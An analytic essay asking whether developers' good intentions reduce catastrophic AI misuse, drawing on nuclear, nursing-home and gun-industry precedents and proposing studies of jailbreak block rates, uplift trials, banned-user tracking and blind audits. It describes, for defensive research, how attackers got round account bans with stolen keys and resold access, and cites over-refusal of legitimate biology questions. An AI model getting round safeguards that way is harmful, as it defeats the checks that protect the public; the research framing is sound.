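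Beginning in the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the roughly 100 U.S. nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners earned money only by selling electricity at market prices. Some politicians feared that these companies would neglect safety to earn more.

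In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared safety changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious violations of safety rules, and workers' exposure to radiation. She found no sign that the sales had made safety worse, and some measures seemed to improve. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

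The likely reason is that many safety problems also stop production. When a fault shuts down a reactor, an independent owner loses income while it is idle, whereas a regulated utility could often pass much of the cost on to its customers. The new owners therefore had a stronger financial reason to maintain their equipment. In the earlier single-company model, the sales raised ℓ, the share of the harm that the company pays for.

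Hausman's results are weaker evidence about the worst accidents. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. The expected number of severe accidents among fifty reactors over ten years would be 0.05. If the sales had doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.1, and there would most likely still be none. Small incidents are a useful substitute only if they have the same causes as large ones. A company could prevent the ordinary faults that interrupt production but neglect a sea wall that is needed only once in a thousand years.

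In both nuclear power and AI, disasters are rare and profit incentives have grown stronger, but the government watches nuclear power more closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down, while no American agency has comparable access to AI companies. Misuse also doesn't usually interrupt an AI company's business. Hausman's study is good evidence that profit doesn't always harm safety, but because of these differences it gives little reason to expect profit to prevent misuse of AI.

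### Nursing homes under private equity

American nursing homes went through a similar change, with a much worse result. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. They bought about 1,700 of the country's roughly 18,500 nursing homes between 2000 and 2017.

Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied private equity buyouts of nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), using the records of millions of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They compared each home before and after its sale with homes that had not been sold. The new owners might have attracted sicker patients, so the economists also relied on patients tending to choose a nearby home. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm should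 have little to do with how ill a patient is.

Researchers estimated that going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm raised short-stay patients' risk of dying during the stay or in the 90 days after it by about 11%. In an earlier version of the paper, they made a similar estimate and calculated that it meant about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. The homes cut nursing staff after they were sold, and their patients were about 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which can keep old people quiet but are dangerous for many of them.

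A nursing home that neglects safety loses less than a nuclear plant that does. Patients and their families can't easily tell whether a death was avoidable, and Medicare pays for a stay whether or not the care is good, so the owner can save money on nurses without losing much income. AI misuse is more like poor nursing home care than a reactor shutdown, because a company can save money on safeguards and few outsiders will notice.

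The study doesn't cleanly test what happens when goodwill disappears, because most American nursing homes were already run for profit. Many of the sales replaced one profit-seeking owner with another that had more debt and less time, so the study may be better evidence about financial pressure than about motives. It is still relevant to Anthropic, because the founders remain in charge but the company now has public shareholders and very large spending commitments.

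Nursing homes also differ greatly from AI. The people harmed are the home's own patients, no criminal is involved, and a rival's carelessness doesn't undo a good home's care. Deaths in nursing homes are also common, which is why the economists could detect an increase of 11%. An 11% increase in the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would be far worse, but nobody could see it in the data.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement

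Smith & Wesson, then one of the largest American handgun makers, is the first example here of a company whose customers punished it for being careful. In March 2000 the company agreed with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments to supply locks with its guns and to develop technology that would let only an authorised user fire them. It also agreed to make its dealers follow stricter rules, including limits on bulk purchases, and to stop supplying dealers whose guns turned up in crimes unusually often. In return, the governments agreed to drop their lawsuits against it or not to bring new ones.

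Many gun owners saw the agreement as a betrayal. The National Rifle Association denounced it, customers organised a boycott and some dealers stopped selling the company's products. Sales reportedly fell by around 40%, and the company laid off workers. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million, with the buyer also taking on its debts. The new George W. Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and much of it never took effect.

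The boycott probably doesn't account for the whole fall in sales, because Americans had bought unusually many guns in 1999. But federal background checks, a rough measure of demand, fell by less than a tenth the next year. Weaker demand therefore leaves most of the fall unexplained, and the boycott probably cost the company a lot of money. Nobody can tell whether the agreement would have reduced shootings, because the company hardly carried it out.

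Smith & Wesson signed its agreement largely to escape lawsuits that could have ruined it, so its restraint came from legal pressure rather than goodwill. The case is more useful as evidence that customers punish restraint regardless of the company's motives.

Guns resemble AI in that someone other than the manufacturer commits the harm, and a criminal can use another brand. Customers who disliked the agreement could switch just as easily, because no other major manufacturer signed it and the same shop sold similar pistols from competitors. Anthropic faced a similar situation when the Pentagon objected to its limits and turned to other suppliers.

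Most of Anthropic's customers are less likely to react this way. American gun owners have powerful organisations, and many owners regard restrictions as an attack on a constitutional right. A bank that buys an AI model has no such attachment to unrestricted access and may prefer a supplier with strong safeguards. A boycott is more likely over safeguards that ordinary users notice and resent, such as identity checks or frequent refusals, than over a filter on questions about pathogens.

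A law that applied to every gun manufacturer would have left the boycotters with no competitor to switch to. Instead, Congress shielded gun makers in 2005 from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. This removed much of the legal pressure that had led Smith & Wesson to sign.

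## What evidence would show that good intent lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse?

Researchers can't compare AI developers by the catastrophes their models contribute to, because there haven't been any. They could compare the owners of nursing homes and chemical plants by their results, because patients die in every nursing home and every chemical plant pollutes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first such attack as still to come and makes nine falsifiable predictions about it.

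A clean record is weak evidence of safety when it is this short. Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in four years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, is e^(−4λ). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which four clean years would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/4 ≈ 0.75

The record is compatible with a rate as high as three catastrophes every four years. Lowering that upper bound to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

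Comparing developers would take even longer. Suppose that models from well-meaning developers contributed to one catastrophe a century, and models from other developers to two. By ordinary statistical standards, it would take about 68 catastrophes, or more than 2,000 years, to show that the difference wasn't luck.

### Blocked requests as a substitute

Researchers need to measure something that happens more often, such as how many harmful test requests a developer's system blocks. Suppose one developer blocks 90% and another blocks 80%. A tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of requests needed for each developer is

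*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 200.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 reflects how much luck affects the two results, and the 0.01 is the square of the difference between them.

The requests must be independent, but versions of the same jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together. If the requests came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the tester would need 5.5 times as many, or about 1,100 per developer, which is still feasible.

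Block rates matter only if blocked attackers do less harm. Suppose an attacker is *u* times as likely to succeed with the model as without it. If a safeguard blocks a share *b* of attackers, and those blocked carry on without AI, the number of successful attacks is proportional to *b* + (1 − *b*)*u*. Raising the block rate from 80% to 90% then cuts successful attacks by about 3% if *u* is 1.3, and by about 19% if *u* is 4. The reduction is smaller if some blocked attackers find another model, or if real attackers are better at getting around safeguards than the testers were.

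Testing more requests can't supply these missing facts. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested safeguards on AI models that answer biology questions and listed the strongest claim each result could support. Because the study measured no real-world outcome, Mahato didn't claim that the safeguards reduced biological risk.

### Measuring intent

To test whether goodwill leads to better safeguards, researchers have to measure the goodwill without looking at the safeguards. Otherwise they could reason in a circle, calling Anthropic well-meaning because it built good classifiers and then explaining the classifiers by its good intentions.

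The existing scores don't separate intent from safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's grades are based partly on safety test results. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments include points for testing models adversarially and for paying outsiders to report flaws. If either score correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, that would be partly because the score already counts safeguards.

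Founding documents can show a company's intent independently of its safeguards against catastrophic misuse, since most companies wrote them before they had any such safeguards. Researchers can also date them exactly. But a mission statement is weak evidence of good intent, because it takes little effort to write and a lawyer can copy one from another company.

Anonymous staff surveys would be more informative. An outside organisation could ask employees at every developer whether their managers would delay a launch by three weeks to add a safety filter that no law required. The answers could still make developers look more careful than they are, because the employees most worried about safety may have left and those who remain may own shares.

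Safety spending is harder to fake than a survey answer, provided that researchers count what a company spent rather than what it promised. OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for its safety team would have made it look more committed than it was. The share of a company's budget spent on safety is a better measure than the total amount, because rich companies spend more on everything. Researchers would also have to exclude spending on the safeguards they want to explain.

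The best measure of a company's intent is probably how it has acted when preventing harm would cost it revenue. Researchers could list the times a company faced this choice before a set date, including the times it chose revenue, which it is unlikely to have advertised. People who don't know how well the company's safeguards work could then rate its intent from descriptions of these choices with the names removed. The ratings must be tested against safeguards introduced after the set date. For example, Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could help predict its safeguards in 2027, but can't explain the ones it already had.

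An old choice may also be weak evidence of a company's present intentions. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 but later returned to military work, so a score based on that decision would have been a poor guide to Google in 2025.

Researchers should publish the scoring rules before they see any results, or they will be tempted to adjust the definition of good intent to fit them. James Zhang similarly proposes that before developers test a model's safety, they state what skills, money and time they assume an attacker has, much as medical researchers publish their plans before a trial.

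### Other explanations for good safeguards

Even a good measure of goodwill might correlate with safeguards for other reasons:

- wealth: a rich company can afford more testers;
- skill: a company with the best researchers may build better filters with no more concern for the public;
- customers: banks and hospitals may demand secure products;
- law: a developer in California faces different rules from one in Beijing;
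- closed release: only a company that keeps its model's weights private can enforce classifiers and account bans.

These factors tend to occur together. The highest scorers on the White House commitments included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have plenty of money, engineers and business customers.

Statistical adjustment can't separate so many explanations with so few companies. Among the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded, a correlation between goodwill and safeguards would have to be at least 0.67 to be statistically significant. Adjusting for the five other factors would raise that threshold to 0.95. More test requests would make each company's block rate more precise but wouldn't increase the number of companies.

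Adjusting for differences between developers can also remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. If a company keeps its weights private because it fears misuse, comparing it only with other closed developers would hide the benefit of that choice. Adjusting for the type of customer creates the same problem, because a hospital may choose a developer for its reputation for caution.

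### Six research designs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same company over time or by assigning safeguards at random.

| Design | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test safeguards before and after a rival releases a model with weak ones | Developers with high goodwill scores keep their safeguards while others loosen them | Both loosen them equally |
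| Test safeguards before and after a change of control or funding | Costly safeguards weaken when profit-minded owners take over, or improve when a well-meaning company gets more money | They stay the same |
| Introduce a safeguard on one product at a time | Misuse falls on each product when it gets the safeguard, and rises less on the others | Misuse doesn't fall, or rises just as much on the others |
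| Track banned users | Most give up or achieve less | Most achieve as much with another tool |
| Run uplift trials with safeguards on and off | People do worse with the safeguards on | They do equally well |
| Audit safeguards without knowing the developer | Earlier goodwill scores predict better safeguards after adjustment for other explanations | They don't |

Evidence that good intent lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse would have to show both that motives matter and that safeguards work, since a well-meaning company could still build useless safeguards. Researchers can test whether motives matter by studying what developers do when a rival releases a model or when control of the company changes, and by running blind audits. They can test whether safeguards prevent misuse, whatever the developer's reasons for building them, by introducing the safeguards in stages, tracking bans and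 running uplift trials.

### When the pressure on a company changes

Comparing a company with itself over time rules out explanations that stay the same, such as the country it operates in. A tester could send the same kinds of harmful requests to several developers every month. When a rival released a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, the tester would already know how often each developer had been blocking those requests. To detect a fall in the share of requests blocked from 90% to 80% at one company while another stayed at 90%, the tester would need about 340 requests per company at each date, because there are four rates to estimate.

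Releases such as Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August were good opportunities to test whether competition leads developers to loosen their safeguards. But most published comparisons test each model once, usually soon after its release. If a company's next model blocks fewer requests, the company may have loosened its safeguards because of a rival, or the new model may be harder to protect. To tell which, testers would need to keep testing the same model with requests that the developer hasn't seen.

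If no company loosens its safeguards, the test won't show whether goodwill or fear of a scandal kept them in place. Companies probably won't loosen their classifiers, because these now cost little to run. Researchers should therefore also measure expensive precautions, for example by recording how many weeks each company tests a model before release.

Studying changes of control is more promising in theory, and worked well for nuclear plants and nursing homes, but economists had about 50 reactors and 1,700 nursing homes to study. Leading AI companies change hands far less often, and something else usually changes at the same time. When Anthropic listed its shares, it gained a great deal of money, which made safeguards easier to afford, and a large group of new shareholders, who may have made them harder to justify. If Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same, these two effects might have cancelled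 out.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, which found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, could still serve as a baseline for Anthropic. If similar but unpublished jailbreaks began to work in 2027, that would be evidence that the listing had weakened the company's safeguards, especially if OpenAI's had held up over the same period. The listing was only about two weeks ago, so it is too early to tell. Apparently no one has published a before-and-after study of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring either.

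### Introducing a safeguard in stages

A company with several products could add a new filter to one in January, another in March and a third in May. If misuse fell on each product just after it got the filter, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. The company should choose the order at random. If it started with the product that criminals were abusing most that month, misuse might have fallen even without the filter.

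The company also needs a way to count misuse that doesn't depend on the filter. A filter that catches 1,000 harmful requests on its first day will add 1,000 cases to recorded misuse, even if it works perfectly. The company could avoid this by using a separate monitor to check a random sample of conversations on every product.

A company may also struggle to decide what to count as misuse. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and the company didn't claim that they intended harm. Anthropic still classed the cases as biological misuse, but a definition that required intent to harm would exclude them.

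Nobody appears to have published results from a randomised introduction of this kind. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's finding that attackers mostly used its less protected models, but the safeguards may not explain this, because the models also differ in price and ability. Anthropic also says the cases it describes are not typical, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

### Tracking banned users

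Companies already publish how many accounts they ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that the number rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, and that 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded.

This doesn't mean that misuse rose nearly eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. The figures also don't show what the banned users did next, which determines *n*, the share of blocked attackers who don't succeed elsewhere.

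To find out, companies could give an independent body coded versions of banned users' phone numbers and payment details. The body would look for matches at other companies without revealing anyone's name. But it couldn't just count matches, because some attackers already use several companies' models, as OpenAI has warned.

A comparison group could help show whether bans drive users to rival models. Suppose a company gives each account a risk score and bans those above 80. People who scored 79 and 81 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 81 lost access. If the banned users then used rival models much more than the others, the ban probably caused the difference. Researchers would also need to know whether the banned users achieved as much with the rival models.

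Attackers can defeat this kind of tracking in several ways. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. In another case, criminals sold what they claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Nobody can track people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

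Attackers may also continue without AI. OpenAI found that the groups it banned had repeatedly added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. A scam network that loses its chatbot can go back to writing its own messages, though probably more slowly. Tracking only accounts at other AI companies would miss attackers who do this.

The effort attackers make to reach a restricted model is another clue. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Given the trouble he took, he evidently thought it was better than the available models, so withholding it probably hindered him. But he is one criminal, and he may have hoped to sell the access.

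Governments sometimes create a natural experiment by cutting off all of a model's users at once, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The users' own behaviour hadn't caused the suspension, so a jump in the use of other models immediately afterwards would be good evidence that people had switched to them. One expert told Scientific American that people would find ways around an outright ban. Rivals' usage records could show how many switched, though most would be ordinary customers, who may behave differently from criminals.

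### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Usually some participants get the model and others get only the internet. To test safeguards, the trial needs a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards on. The difference in results between the two groups that use the model is the effect of the safeguards.

In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in mid-2025, participants attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had no safety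 classifiers switched on, and there was no third group using models with classifiers, so the trial could measure only the effect of access to AI, not whether the classifiers reduced it.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.4. Block rates matter little if the true effect is near the bottom of this range, but a good deal more if it is near the top.

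The result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis found that 56 of 60 people in the AI group requested the right materials. But many also requested wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many of the failures that others had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes.

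People gain much more from AI in written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models had safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused. The study had no group using models without safeguards, so it can't show whether the safeguards reduced how much AI helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing gains in written tests with gains in a laboratory, because the two measure different abilities.

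Amazon has come closest to testing a model before and after adding safeguards. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some planned with the model, some without it, and some first without it and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. To exceed the study's threshold, the model had to help people both write a new plan and improve an old one, by at least a tenth of the grading scale in each case. It did so only for radiological weapons.

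Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the protected model no longer exceeded their thresholds in a retest, but they don't give the figures. A score could fall from just above a threshold to just below it by chance. Because Amazon did not randomly assign people to the protected and unprotected versions, the participants or graders might also have differed. The result suggests that the safeguards worked, but it doesn't show how well.

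A trial like this is informative only if the model is dangerous without safeguards, because safeguards can't remove help that the model doesn't give. Amazon's model fell short of the threshold for material help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons even before the changes, so the retest is weak evidence about whether safeguards prevent such help.

Smaller trials are easy to overinterpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared ten people using a new model, Beam, with ten using Kimi K3. It found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial couldn't show this because every participant had an AI model, so it could have found the same result even if both models had helped a great deal.

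Anthropic's expert trials have a different weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the company's threshold of 2. Anthropic published no margin of error, so the true figure could easily have been above 2. Outsiders can't repeat the trials, and the company has an interest in staying below the threshold.

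A proper trial of safeguards would be large. Suppose that an unprotected model doubled the completion rate in Hong and colleagues' trial from 6.6% to 13.2%, and that safeguards removed the whole benefit. By the earlier formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each of three groups, or 950 in all. If each spent 156 hours in the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues' schedule allowed, participants would spend almost 150,000 hours there in total. Researchers would need only about 200 people per group if they used a cell-culture task that 55% of participants completed without AI and 69% with it, but growing cells is very different from making a weapon.

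Another problem is that researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, but a good filter shouldn't block work on a safe one. A trial that uses a safe virus may therefore never test the safeguards. A developer could solve this by training a classifier that treats the safe virus as forbidden and is otherwise as strict as its real classifier. The trial would then measure how well that kind of safeguard works without teaching anyone to make a weapon.

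### Blind audits

Testers who know a model comes from a reputable company may give up sooner, or interpret a vague answer more generously. An auditor could hide the developers' names and send every request through the same interface. Testers could still recognize some models by their style or because the output includes the model's name, so the auditor should ask them to guess the developer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the audit isn't blind. Even then, people who see only edited answers could do the grading.

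FAR.AI compared four companies using an automated grader, which reduced the room for favouritism. But the comparison had no independent measure of goodwill, and even with one, four companies would have been too few to support a conclusion.

An audit should also record how many legitimate requests each system refuses, and compare developers at similar refusal rates. Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% of a set of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 refused none.

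Auditors also have to identify whether the model or an added filter blocked the requests. Mahato tested six combinations of an AI model and an added filter. Two, both using Claude Opus, passed a test of blocking risky questions more often than harmless ones. The model's own refusals accounted for the difference, and the added filters either had no effect on it or made it slightly smaller. An audit of a company that resells Claude could therefore wrongly attribute the results of Anthropic's work to the reseller's good intentions.

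### What companies would have to release

Most of these studies need information that only developers have:

- the date of every change to a safeguard, with access to earlier versions for testing;
- misuse found in random samples of conversations, by product and type of harm;
- the reasons for bans, and coded details that allow independent researchers to look for the same users elsewhere;
- versions of models without safeguards, for use in supervised uplift trials;
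- records of launch decisions, including what managers expected each delay or safeguard to cost.

Launch records would be the best evidence on *d*, the chance that goodwill changes a decision. If managers approved a filter after writing that it would cost $50 million and bring in no revenue, profit would be an unlikely explanation. Goodwill wouldn't be needed to explain the approval if they had written that a large customer insisted on the filter. Companies should preserve these records before anyone knows how a decision turned out, because managers may later believe they acted on moral grounds when they made a business decision that happened to turn out well.

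Companies have good reasons not to publish all of this. A public list of weak filters would help attackers, and conversations contain customers' secrets. An independent body could hold the data and publish only the results, much as METR saw material that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. Participation would have to be compulsory or nearly universal, because if only companies with good records took part, researchers would have no careless companies to compare them with.
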